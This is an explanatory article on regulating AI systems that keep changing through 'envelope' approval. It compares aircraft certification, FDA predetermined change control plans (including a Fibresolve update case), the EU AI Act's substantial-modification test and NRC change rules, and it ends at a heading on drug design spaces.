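# Approving adaptive AI systems by an envelope of permitted behavior

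## What it means to approve an envelope instead of a fixed system

Many products, including airliners and medical devices, need a public authority's approval before anyone may sell or use them. Aviation and health authorities usually examine and approve one version of a product. Envelope approval is an alternative for products that keep changing. The authority approves a bounded set of future versions, operating states or actions (the envelope), and the maker or operator may move within that set without seeking approval again.

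Interest in approving an envelope has grown with AI, because makers often retrain and update AI products and some products choose their own actions as they run. Most of the tools for this come from three existing practices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes some medical devices with a predetermined change control plan, which lists future modifications and the tests each must pass before release. Engineers in aviation and robotics use runtime assurance, a design in which a trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the controller can break a safety limit. Developers of hazardous systems write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

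### What an ordinary approval covers

US aviation law sets out the usual arrangement. Under *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design after finding that the design and the product meet the applicable requirements and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Each airplane built to the design then needs its own airworthiness approval, in which the FAA certifies that the airplane conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Nobody repeats the whole test program on every airplane, because the original evidence still applies when the new airplane is the same as the tested one in the respects that matter.

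That inference depends on the configuration being the same, so the rules fix it. The approved design includes the drawings and specifications that define the configuration. Unless the FAA agrees, an applicant may not alter the aircraft between showing that it complies and presenting it for the FAA's own tests. This is fixed-configuration approval, which covers one specified version of a system, so a significant change needs a new approval. But the FAA sorts changes into minor and major, and requires an entirely new type certificate only for a change so extensive that compliance has to be investigated more or less from the beginning.

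Computer security certification is stricter. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a certificate covers only the stated versions and configurations. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives the example of a product that loses its cover when it goes from v1.0 to v1.0.1. Under the official terminology in Common Criteria (2004), even the same basic version counts as a changed product once it moves to a different hardware or software platform. A certificate can be extended to a changed version, but only after that version has gone through a maintenance process.

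### How adaptive systems break the tie

These approvals depend on the system staying the same, and retraining is the simplest way to change it. A trained model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and retraining replaces them with a new fixed set. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* gives the example of a program that looks for suspicious breast lesions in digital mammograms. Its maker might retrain it on new images of the same type, from the same kind of patient, to raise its sensitivity. The purpose and type of input stay the same, but the output for any given image may change. Comparing the old and new weights reveals far less about the change than an engineer could learn by comparing two sets of drawings.

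Software updates raise the same difficulty more often and in more places. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing its own actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) notes that an agent can change through its prompt, tools, configuration, persistent memory, learned skills, subagents and surrounding software (the "harness"). A certificate that named only the model version would not cover most of these changes.

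A system that chooses its actions at runtime can behave in new ways without any change to the product. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and concludes that evaluators have to judge whole sequences of actions in context, whereas classical testing often judges single outputs. An agent's faults often come from the way planner, memory, tools and users interact, so components that each passed their tests may still do something together that no tester saw. Only 14 of the 262 papers deal mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time, which is the property a lasting approval most needs. That count measures how much research has been published on the question, not how good it is.

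Three kinds of system follow from this, and they call for different treatment.

The FDA's 2019 paper calls a model frozen after training "locked". It gives the same result each time it gets the same input, and it does not change with use. The FAA's 2024 roadmap uses the term "learned" AI, and the agency says, in a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, that developers can assure its safety as part of design and validation. Approving a fixed configuration works well enough for such a model until the maker wants to retrain it. The product then becomes a series of frozen versions, c0, c1, c2 and so on, each of which can be tested before release.

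**A model that keeps learning in use** has no such gap unless a designer builds one in. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes continual learning, which accumulates changes, from retraining, which replaces one checkpoint with another. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken its original safety profile. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing workplace robots, states that a robot that learns on site may be a substantively different system 90 days after its assessment. It also describes a gated mode, in which behavior changes only through versioned releases with regression tests. Gating turns a continual learner back into a series of frozen versions, but it slows learning.

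Most of the difficulty with AI agents comes from models whose weights are frozen but whose actions are open-ended. The weights may stay the same for months while the agent writes code, moves money or sends messages that nobody anticipated. Such a model often fails the FDA's definition of "locked" even though its weights don't change. Mirto and colleagues note that chance in the model's inference, plans that depend on what it finds and changes in which tools are available can all produce different sequences of actions from the same starting state. An FAA (2024) presentation describes learned AI as yielding deterministic algorithms, which is also a poor description of an agent. Frozen agents are hard to place in older classifications too. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) divides AI into locked, updated and self-optimizing systems, and counts finding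 solutions to new problems as a mark of the self-optimizing kind, but a frozen agent does this with locked weights.

Real products mix these kinds. For example, an agent that has fixed weights but edits its own memory is frozen in one component and learning in another.

### The four parts of an envelope

To approve an envelope, an authority needs a boundary, evidence that everything inside it is acceptable, a membership check to determine whether a given change, state or action is inside, and an exit response for when the system leaves or is about to leave. These four parts provide a common way to compare the methods of the FDA, control engineers and safety-case writers, who use different vocabularies, but no regulator applies them as a legal test.

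The aircraft flight envelope has all four. Engineers plot airspeed against load factor (roughly, the lifting force on the airplane divided by its weight) and draw a closed line around the permitted combinations. For large airplanes, the eCFR requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination on and within that line. Because no test program can cover every combination, the rules require engineers to investigate enough points to be sure of finding the maximum load on each part of the structure. In flight, the crew does the membership check with the help of a speed warning. According to *Section 25.1505* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), pilots may not deliberately exceed the maximum operating speed in climb, cruise or descent, except in flight tests and pilot training. The exit response is to slow the airplane back to that limit. After the warning, and allowing for reaction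 time, a pilot of ordinary skill must be able to do this without passing the higher speed for which engineers designed the structure. The response must therefore begin with enough margin to work. One calculation of that margin assumes that an upset airplane spends 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one before anyone pulls up.

An aircraft certificate, then, is already an envelope approval in one respect. It fixes the design and leaves the flight open, within limits.

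The logical difference is easy to write down. Let c0 be the configuration that the authority examined, let E be the envelope, and let S(x) mean "x is acceptably safe". Fixed-configuration approval needs evidence for

S(c0).

Envelope approval needs evidence for

for every x in E, S(x).

If c0 belongs to E, the claim about E implies the claim about c0, but the reverse does not hold. Testing a thousand members of E and finding them all safe does not prove the claim about E if others remain untested. Extending the conclusion to those members requires further justification.

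Engineers use the theory of structures to predict where the worst loads on an airframe will fall. The rules let them rely on analysis without tests only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Evaluators have no comparably trusted theory for predicting which inputs a neural network will handle worst, or which sequence of tool calls will lead an agent into trouble. This is the main reason to be careful with the analogy between airframes and AI systems.

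A change control plan avoids the problem by postponing part of the evidence. When the regulator approves the plan, most of the versions it covers do not exist yet. The regulator instead accepts a conditional claim: for every version x in the envelope E, if x passes test T, then S(x). The maker then runs T on each new version. The regulator no longer has to foresee the versions, but has to be confident that a bad version would fail T.

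Another option, proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), is for an authority to certify a maximum rate, δ, at which a system may produce outputs outside its certified class of behavior across its operational domain. The authority would also fix ε, the amount of variation in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system must tolerate without its behavior becoming unstable. Engineering alone cannot determine either number, and setting δ means deciding how much failure the public should accept. An advantage of the proposal is that someone must state that decision openly. But the system may still fail, and a limit on the average failure rate in ordinary use offers little reassurance where a single failure could be catastrophic.

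Set notation also makes clear when a revised envelope needs new evidence. The old evidence still covers a new envelope that lies wholly inside the old one, but any added region needs evidence of its own. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) bases a certification scheme on this, in which a robot starts with a narrow operational envelope and gets a wider one through demonstrated performance. Some revisions restrict the envelope in one respect and extend it in another. For example, an operator might lower a trading agent's position limit and also open a new market to it. In Shajari's formal treatment, the old and new envelopes are then incomparable because each allows something the other forbids, so the revision is not a tightening even though the position limit fell.

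Approval of an envelope is valid only while the conditions behind the evidence hold. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that evaluators approved under stated assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can make those assumptions false even if nobody has changed the model, the strategy or the tools. The set of permitted actions should then shrink, perhaps to recommendations only. For the same reason, the check that an action is inside the envelope has to happen at the point where the action takes effect. An order that was within the limits when it joined a queue may be outside them by the time a worker submits it.

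### Envelopes of changes and envelopes of actions

So far, x has stood for two different things. In an envelope of changes, x is a version of the product, and the envelope is the set of modifications that the maker may release without a new approval. In an envelope of actions, x is a state or action of the running system, and the envelope is the set of states it may enter or actions it may take.

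Change control plans set limits on new versions of a system. The FDA's 2019 paper describes a "region of potential changes" around the original device. Under that proposal, the maker would document a modification inside the region and file the record, while a modification beyond the authorized intended use would normally require a new submission. Checking whether a modification falls inside the region happens before release and can take weeks. If it falls outside, the maker files paperwork and waits, which does not harm patients as long as the old version remains acceptable.

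Runtime assurance keeps a system's states or actions within an envelope. A monitor must check whether a state or action is inside the envelope before the next action does damage. If it is outside, the system must immediately switch to a simpler backup controller or stop the machine. The check does not depend on how the controller chose the action. If the monitor and backup are sound, the limit holds for any version of the controller, so engineers can use a controller they do not trust.

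Neither kind of envelope can replace the other. A change control plan does little about a frozen agent that takes a harmful action, because the plan only covers changes between versions. A monitor is little help with the mammography program's mistakes, because "no lesion" is a permitted output whether or not it is true. Those mistakes show up only in tests against known diagnoses, which should be run before release.

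A safety case is an argument that the boundary is in the right place, that the evidence covers everything inside it, and that the boundary check and the exit response will work when needed. It sets no boundary itself, but it can cover an envelope of changes, an envelope of actions or both, so the three approaches can be combined. For example, a robot maker could have a plan for releasing new versions of the navigation model, run every version behind a monitor that limits speed near people, and write one safety case for the whole arrangement.

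The combination has a weak point where the envelopes meet. If the monitor reads positions from the navigation model, a new version that reports them slightly differently may pass every test in the change plan and still leave the monitor working from wrong numbers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes updates that keep to their component's interface contract, which may need only local re-assurance, from updates that shift the boundary between components, which may invalidate several of the claims that rest on that boundary. A change plan for a monitored system must therefore include whatever the monitor relies on within its own boundary.

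## How a predetermined change control plan works

The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the medical device it covers. After that, the maker may release any change the plan describes without the FDA reviewing it first, provided the change passes the plan's tests.

Without a plan, a significant change generally needs a new submission by one of three routes. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices. The 510(k) route is for devices that the maker can show are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. De Novo classification is for less risky devices that have no predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median review time for devices authorized in 2024 was 151 days for 510(k)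 and 372 days for De Novo. At that pace, a maker that retrained its model every quarter would have the next version ready before the FDA had finished reviewing the last one.

### From a proposal to a statute

The FDA introduced the plan in its 2019 discussion paper as a document with two parts. The "SaMD Pre-Specifications" (SaMD means software as a medical device) listed the changes a maker intended to make, and the "Algorithm Change Protocol" set out how the maker would make and test them. Congress wrote the plan into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

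Under that section, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a maker needs no new application for a change consistent with an authorized plan. The FDA may authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a maker can't get an inadequate device onto the market by promising to fix it later. A device cleared through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require performance standards, labeling updates that reflect the changes, and notification if the device stops working as intended.

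The section also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A company that wants to show equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, not one the maker later changed under the plan. Otherwise, one company's unreviewed update could become the benchmark for another company's clearance. A changed version becomes an eligible predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

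Most of the working detail is in FDA guidance, which is not legally binding. The FDA published a draft in 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 (FDA, 2024). Baumhardt (2025), a specialist in device regulation, found that little had changed from the draft except the scope, which widened from machine learning to all AI. The current version came out under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025).

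The reported difference between the two final versions is that the August update removed Biden-era references, according to the newsletter of The FDA Group. In the December text, the FDA took its definitions of AI and machine learning from an executive order by President Biden and described its advice as consistent with his administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. The procedure appears unchanged, though there may be smaller edits to the wording. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same review routes, decision flowchart and example scenarios, and the law firm Knobbe Martens gives the same definition of a plan.

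### The three documents

A plan now has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software analyzes a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should reach. For the alarm software, the false-alarm rate should fall significantly. Sensitivity, the share of unstable patients for whom the alarm sounds, should be no more than a preset margin z below the original device's level y, a criterion called non-inferiority. The FDA used letters because the example is invented, and it expects specific criteria in a real plan whenever possible.

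The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change, and it has four components. Data management covers how the maker will collect, label and divide new data. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers a retraining, such as a set amount of new data or signs of drift. Performance evaluation covers the metrics, statistical tests and pass marks. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original, which helps catch small losses that add up over repeated updates. Update procedures cover how a release reaches hospitals, what users learn about it and how the maker will monitor its performance afterwards.

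In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device without changes to versions that each include just one change. The maker then discusses the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and the combined effect of all the changes.

The conditional claim behind an envelope of changes is that a version within the envelope E is safe if it passes the test T. The description defines E, the protocol defines T, and the impact assessment gives reasons to believe that a version that passes T is safe. The FDA also suggests a table linking each planned change to the methods that will test it, so that every change in E has a matching part of T.

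### What a plan may change

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for a plan. The first is better performance from retraining on new data of the same kind. The second is a change of inputs, such as supporting a new make of scanner or, within limits, adding a variable like the patient's age. The third is a change in how the device is used within the population it already serves, such as adding a specific claim about a subgroup for which the maker now has enough data.

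All of the planned changes have to stay within the device's original intended use. The FDA derives this limit from the conditions in Section 515C, which does not contain the words "intended use". The agency is nearly as strict about the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients. It thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would still be safe and effective with new indications, though it might accept a smaller change, such as naming an additional device that works with the product.

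Suppose the maker of the alarm software retrains it and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. This ability could benefit patients, but it falls outside the plan, so the maker has to make a new submission before claiming it. The plan contained no methods for testing predictions of a future state, so T cannot measure the new ability.

Marketing can undermine this limit. Almarie and colleagues cite a review which found that nearly a fifth of AI devices sold in the United States were advertised with capabilities beyond their cleared indications. A change control plan does not prevent a maker from advertising new capabilities without changing the model.

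Makers also have to state whether a person or the software will implement each change. The FDA treats automatic changes as "continuous learning" and is willing to consider them, but describes them as more complex. It suggests that makers limit how far an automatic update can go and advises them to discuss such plans with reviewers early.

The maker also chooses between global changes, which are the same on every device, and local changes, which adapt the product to one hospital or even one patient. For local changes, the maker has to explain what local conditions justify a difference. Local adaptation could help a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. But if fifty hospitals each have their own adaptation, there are fifty versions to test, each with fewer local cases to test it on, and a later global update has to work with all of them.

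### From submission to release

The FDA encourages makers to show it a draft plan before applying, but it authorizes a plan only as part of a decision on the device itself. A company whose device is already on the market without a plan therefore needs a new submission to add one. The plan is a separate section of the submission, with a title and version number. Reviewers may ask for revisions, and if problems remain, the maker can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorized. If the FDA accepts the plan, it identifies the exact version in its authorization letter.

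When the maker has a new version of the software, it does the membership check itself. It checks whether the plan specified the change and whether it made and tested the change by the methods in the protocol. If both are true, the maker records the analysis, updates the labeling and releases the new version, keeping the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. If it later applies for some other change, it summarizes the updates made so far, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

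This relies heavily on the company's quality system, its internal procedures for design, testing and records. For a PMA device, the FDA must refuse the plan if manufacturing does not conform to the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance over quality failures only if they are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. Of the 168 machine-learning devices that Almarie and colleagues counted for 2024, 159 came through the 510(k) route, so the weaker check applies to most of the market.

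If a new version fails its criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and does not release the change, so the old version stays in use. If the maker investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, it may run the test again. This exception is reasonable if, for example, someone loaded the wrong files, but it is also a loophole that needs watching. A bad version with a 5% chance of passing by luck has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

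Departing from the plan is more serious than failing a test. If a maker releases a listed change without following the protocol, the change probably needed a new submission. The FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to ship in interstate commerce and can lead to seizure or a court order. A maker never has to use its plan and may send a change for ordinary review instead. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may or may not need a submission. Changing the plan itself usually requires one.

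### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and is hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases. When scans are inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a real risk of death. The FDA authorized Fibresolve by the De Novo route in 2024, along with a plan that still uses the two-part vocabulary of the 2019 proposal. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe an update made under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. They write that they developed Fibresolve, and their affiliations include its maker, IMVARIA, so the paper is largely the developers' account of their own product.

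Version 1 is a neural network that takes only chest CT scans as input. The update, version 2, keeps that network and adds a second one, a vision transformer, which relates all parts of a scan to one another and also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out). The software combines the two networks' results. If the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 alone. The change is close to the FDA's example of adding age as an input.

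The plan set the pass marks in advance. Version 2 had to meet the same endpoints as the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity (the share of patients without IPF whom the software correctly clears) above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1, with a margin of ten percentage points. That margin is wide enough that a true loss of just under ten points in sensitivity would count as acceptable, which would mean about eight more missed diagnoses among the 83 patients with IPF in the test.

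Both versions analyzed scans from the 300 patients in the study that had supported the original authorization. The patients, 83 with IPF and 217 without, came from two US centers. For nearly 95% of them, surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
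| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (31.0–51.7) | 44.6% (34.4–55.3) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (81.5–90.5) | 88.0% (83.0–91.7) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% (39.8–69.3) | 57.5% (42.2–71.5) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% (73.7–88.8) | 84.5% (76.0–90.4) |

Version 2 passed the non-inferiority test. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, and its specificity was 1.4 points higher, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 3.7 points better. Neither interval comes near a ten-point loss. On the full group, Version 2 was also well above both original thresholds. On thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for, the specificity interval extends below 80%, but the plan applied the endpoints to overall performance.

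Whether version 2 is better is much less clear. The two versions disagreed about only ten of the 300 patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of those and version 1 about two. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and acknowledge that it was not statistically significant. Among patients whose lung function was still good, each version found only 11.8% of cases, so the new inputs did not help with the early disease that is hardest to spot.

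Running both versions on the same patients avoids the differences between two separate groups, and it costs far less than a new clinical study. No patient in the test had been in the training data. However, the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on this group when they built version 2, and the FDA's guidance warns makers to guard against bias when they reuse test data. The records also came from collections that ended in 2018, so the test couldn't show whether the software suits today's scanners and patients. Of the 300 patients, 29 had no lung-capacity reading and went to the version 1 fallback, so the two versions could not have disagreed about them. Including them makes the versions look slightly more alike than they are.

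As designed, the plan let the developers make one substantial change without a new review. There is decent evidence that the change did no harm, but the plan did not require the developers to show that it was beneficial.

### Uptake and international principles

Almarie and colleagues found predetermined change control plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). Radiology accounted for 15 of the 28, but that was only 12% of its 125 devices. Four of ten neurology devices and three of five anesthesiology devices had a plan. US companies included plans about twice as often as foreign ones (17 of 71 devices, compared with 11 of 97).

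Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers were unsure how to put such plans into practice. Timing probably matters too. The final guidance appeared only on December 4, 2024, so makers of most of these devices had to work from the draft. The 2024 figure is therefore better read as a baseline than as evidence of how well the guidance works.

Regulators in other countries have taken up the idea. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) known as N90, sets out five principles. A plan should be focused and bounded, with specific changes within the product's original intended use. It should be based on risk, and on evidence gathered throughout the product's life. It should be transparent, so that users know how the software performs before and after a change. Finally, the maker should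 manage the plan from a "total product lifecycle" perspective, using new data and users' experience as they arrive.

The forum's three documents closely match the FDA's, but N90 covers all medical device software, with or without AI. It is also firmer on a couple of points. Pass marks should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. To show that a pass mark is clinically meaningful, a maker would have to explain why losing up to ten points of sensitivity is acceptable for patients. It would not be enough to cite the lower end of the old version's confidence interval, which is where Fibresolve's margin came from. Makers should also keep monitoring the cumulative effect of their changes and confirm that the evidence still supports the intended use.

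N90 creates no legal duties, and some countries do not accept plans at all. Those that do may differ on which changes need a submission, and some may not allow local changes. A company could therefore be allowed to update its software in one country but have to wait to make the same update in another. The IMDRF also admits that a plan makes the first submission slower and more expensive. It suggests that makers worried about a delayed launch could leave the plan out at first and include it when they submit their first change.

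### Are plans too narrow for systems that keep learning?

A plan allows only a few changes, each described in advance. The FDA recommends "only a limited number of modifications that are specific", and its officials repeated the advice to industry in a webinar, transcribed in *Final Guidance* (2025). An obvious complaint is that this does not suit a learning system, the point of which is that nobody knows in advance what it will learn.

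The regulators' stated reason is that they have to be able to review the plan. Before authorizing it, the FDA has to reach a conclusion about the device with every change in it. The IMDRF points out that some regulators have a legal deadline for each submission, with or without a plan, so each extra change leaves less time to review the others. Interactions between changes make the review harder. Three independent changes can produce seven different modified devices, depending on which ones the maker has released, and ten can produce 1,023. No one will test all of those, and an impact assessment that covers ten changes has to rely much more on argument than one that covers two.

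A plan that limits the number of changes can still allow many releases. "Retrain on new data of the same type" is one change, and a maker can use it every month for years. The IMDRF specifically mentions repeated changes as a good use of plans, and the FDA accepts that updates might range from yearly to continuous. A narrow plan may cover almost everything the maker wants for a product like the mammography program in the FDA's 2019 paper, which needs to do the same job better as data accumulate.

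A predetermined change control plan works less well for a system that learns continuously, mainly because of testing. Each release must be compared with the original on data the developers haven't seen. If the same test set is used to judge hundreds of versions, some will pass because they happen to suit it. Fresh test data require new patients with confirmed diagnoses, which take time for a disease like IPF. In the Fibresolve group, the median wait from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A maker can automate the test and let the software update itself whenever it passes, but the pace of updates is still limited by how quickly good test data become available.

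The objection is strongest where the maker can't describe the change, as when a model gains a new ability or begins to serve a different purpose. This limit is deliberate, because a regulator that approved "whatever the system learns" would have no E to examine and no way to choose T. The FDA does leave some room for wider plans, noting that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes, but in practice the maker has to devise the test. Asked about generative AI at the webinar, the FDA's Amir Khan replied that the guidance applies to it but has no specific recommendations for it, and he encouraged makers to discuss their plans with the agency before submitting them.

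## Legal tests for when a change needs a new approval

A change control plan covers only the changes a maker thought of in advance. For other changes, the law needs a general test of whether a new approval is necessary, and existing tests differ a lot. Under the European Union's AI Act, the answer depends on whether the change affects the system's compliance or its purpose. A US nuclear plant operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis. A drug company checks whether its manufacturing settings are still inside a region the regulator approved.

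### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Before the system goes on the market, the provider, usually the company that sells it, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. For recruitment tools and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself under Article 43(2), so no outside body approves the system.

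A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new and needs a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that under Article 3(23) a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose that the assessment covered. The envelope therefore contains every change the provider foresaw, plus any unforeseen change that affects neither compliance nor the intended purpose.

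Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them during the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr gives the example of performance that shifts as a system learns from its users' feedback, and adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The exemption resembles an FDA change control plan, but neither article requires each new version to pass a specific test.

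It is unclear how likely a change must be to affect compliance before it requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) covers changes that do affect compliance, but according to *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a new assessment is appropriate after any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A provider that switches operating systems and expects no effect could therefore need a new assessment under the recital but not under the article. It could test the changed system to find out whether compliance is affected, but that is already much of the work of a new assessment. The "Blue Guide", the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, reduces this work by letting companies reuse tests of anything the modification did not touch.

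Schnurr uses a hypothetical retailer to show that many ordinary changes are hard to classify. The retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If it starts using the system to assess its own staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The classification is less clear if the retailer applies the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowers the shortlist cutoff through the vendor's own settings page. Lowering the cutoff may change who gets an interview, even though it doesn't change the code or training data.

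Whether a later change needs a new approval depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but foresees more changes. Providers therefore have a reason to list as many changes as possible, and the Act's protection then depends on whether they had real evidence for the changes they listed.

The definition also applies to one system at a time. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a program that scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second vendor's program uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, so the recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody changed the alarm program.

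None of these high-risk rules apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

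The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but they cover only which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. In June, Schnurr wrote that the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidance about substantial modification. The nearest substitute is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU cybersecurity law that defines substantial modification in a very similar way. There, the Commission advises companies to consider whether a software update introduces new ways to attack the product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

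### The eight criteria for nuclear plants

US nuclear operators have a much more detailed test. Before a plant can run, its owner submits a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, possible accidents and the calculations showing that the plant would withstand them. *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets the license holder alter the plant or procedures described in that report without a license amendment, but only if the change leaves the license's technical specifications as they are and meets none of eight criteria.

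Four of the criteria concern dangers that the report already covers. The operator needs an amendment if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in

- the frequency of an accident,
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions,
- the consequences of an accident, or
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

Two more apply if the change would create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of an equipment malfunction with a different result. A seventh applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel. The last applies if the operator departs from the report's method of evaluation, because the operator could otherwise make a change look safe by choosing a more favorable calculation.

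The criteria about new dangers can require an amendment even for a change that makes a plant more reliable on average. Suppose an operator replaces two independent controllers with two copies of one computer program. Each copy might fail less often than the device it replaced, but a single bug could stop both at once. If the report covered only separate failures, the operator needs an amendment.

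The license holder makes all these judgments itself. It must write down why no criterion applies and, for changes to the plant, keep that record until the license ends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation at least every 24 months, so it may learn of a change almost two years after the license holder made it. This places a great deal of trust in a company that saves money whenever it finds that no criterion applies. The safety report makes that trust more reasonable because it gives an inspector something specific to check the company's reasoning against.

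The starting point for comparison shifts because each evaluation uses the safety report as updated, including earlier changes that the operator made under the same rule. The rule does not limit the total of many minimal increases, although the barrier limits stay fixed. The FDA's recommended comparison with the original device guards better against this accumulation.

This rule itself arose from disagreement over what an older one meant. The Federal Register (1999) notice that introduced the eight criteria describes the earlier test, under which an operator needed approval for an "unreviewed safety question". In its 2026 proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says operators had applied the older criteria inconsistently. The phrase "affects compliance" in the AI Act could cause the same problem, because it is at least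 as open to interpretation.

The NRC published the proposal on July 1, 2026, in *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades*. The proposal would let operators use calculated risk to show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunction likelihood is minimal. They would estimate how much their change raises the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity, using a model that the NRC has already accepted for another purpose. They would also have to preserve safety margins and backup protections. The other six criteria would still apply.

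The proposal would also relax the rule on methods of evaluation. An operator could adopt a new computer model without asking the NRC first, if the model passed checks under a program the NRC had already approved. This works like a change control plan, but the NRC would still require a tailored checking process for each method of evaluation, because a process that works for one kind of reactor physics may not work for another. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor rule the NRC had finalized under the same executive order.

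### Design spaces and change protocols for drugs

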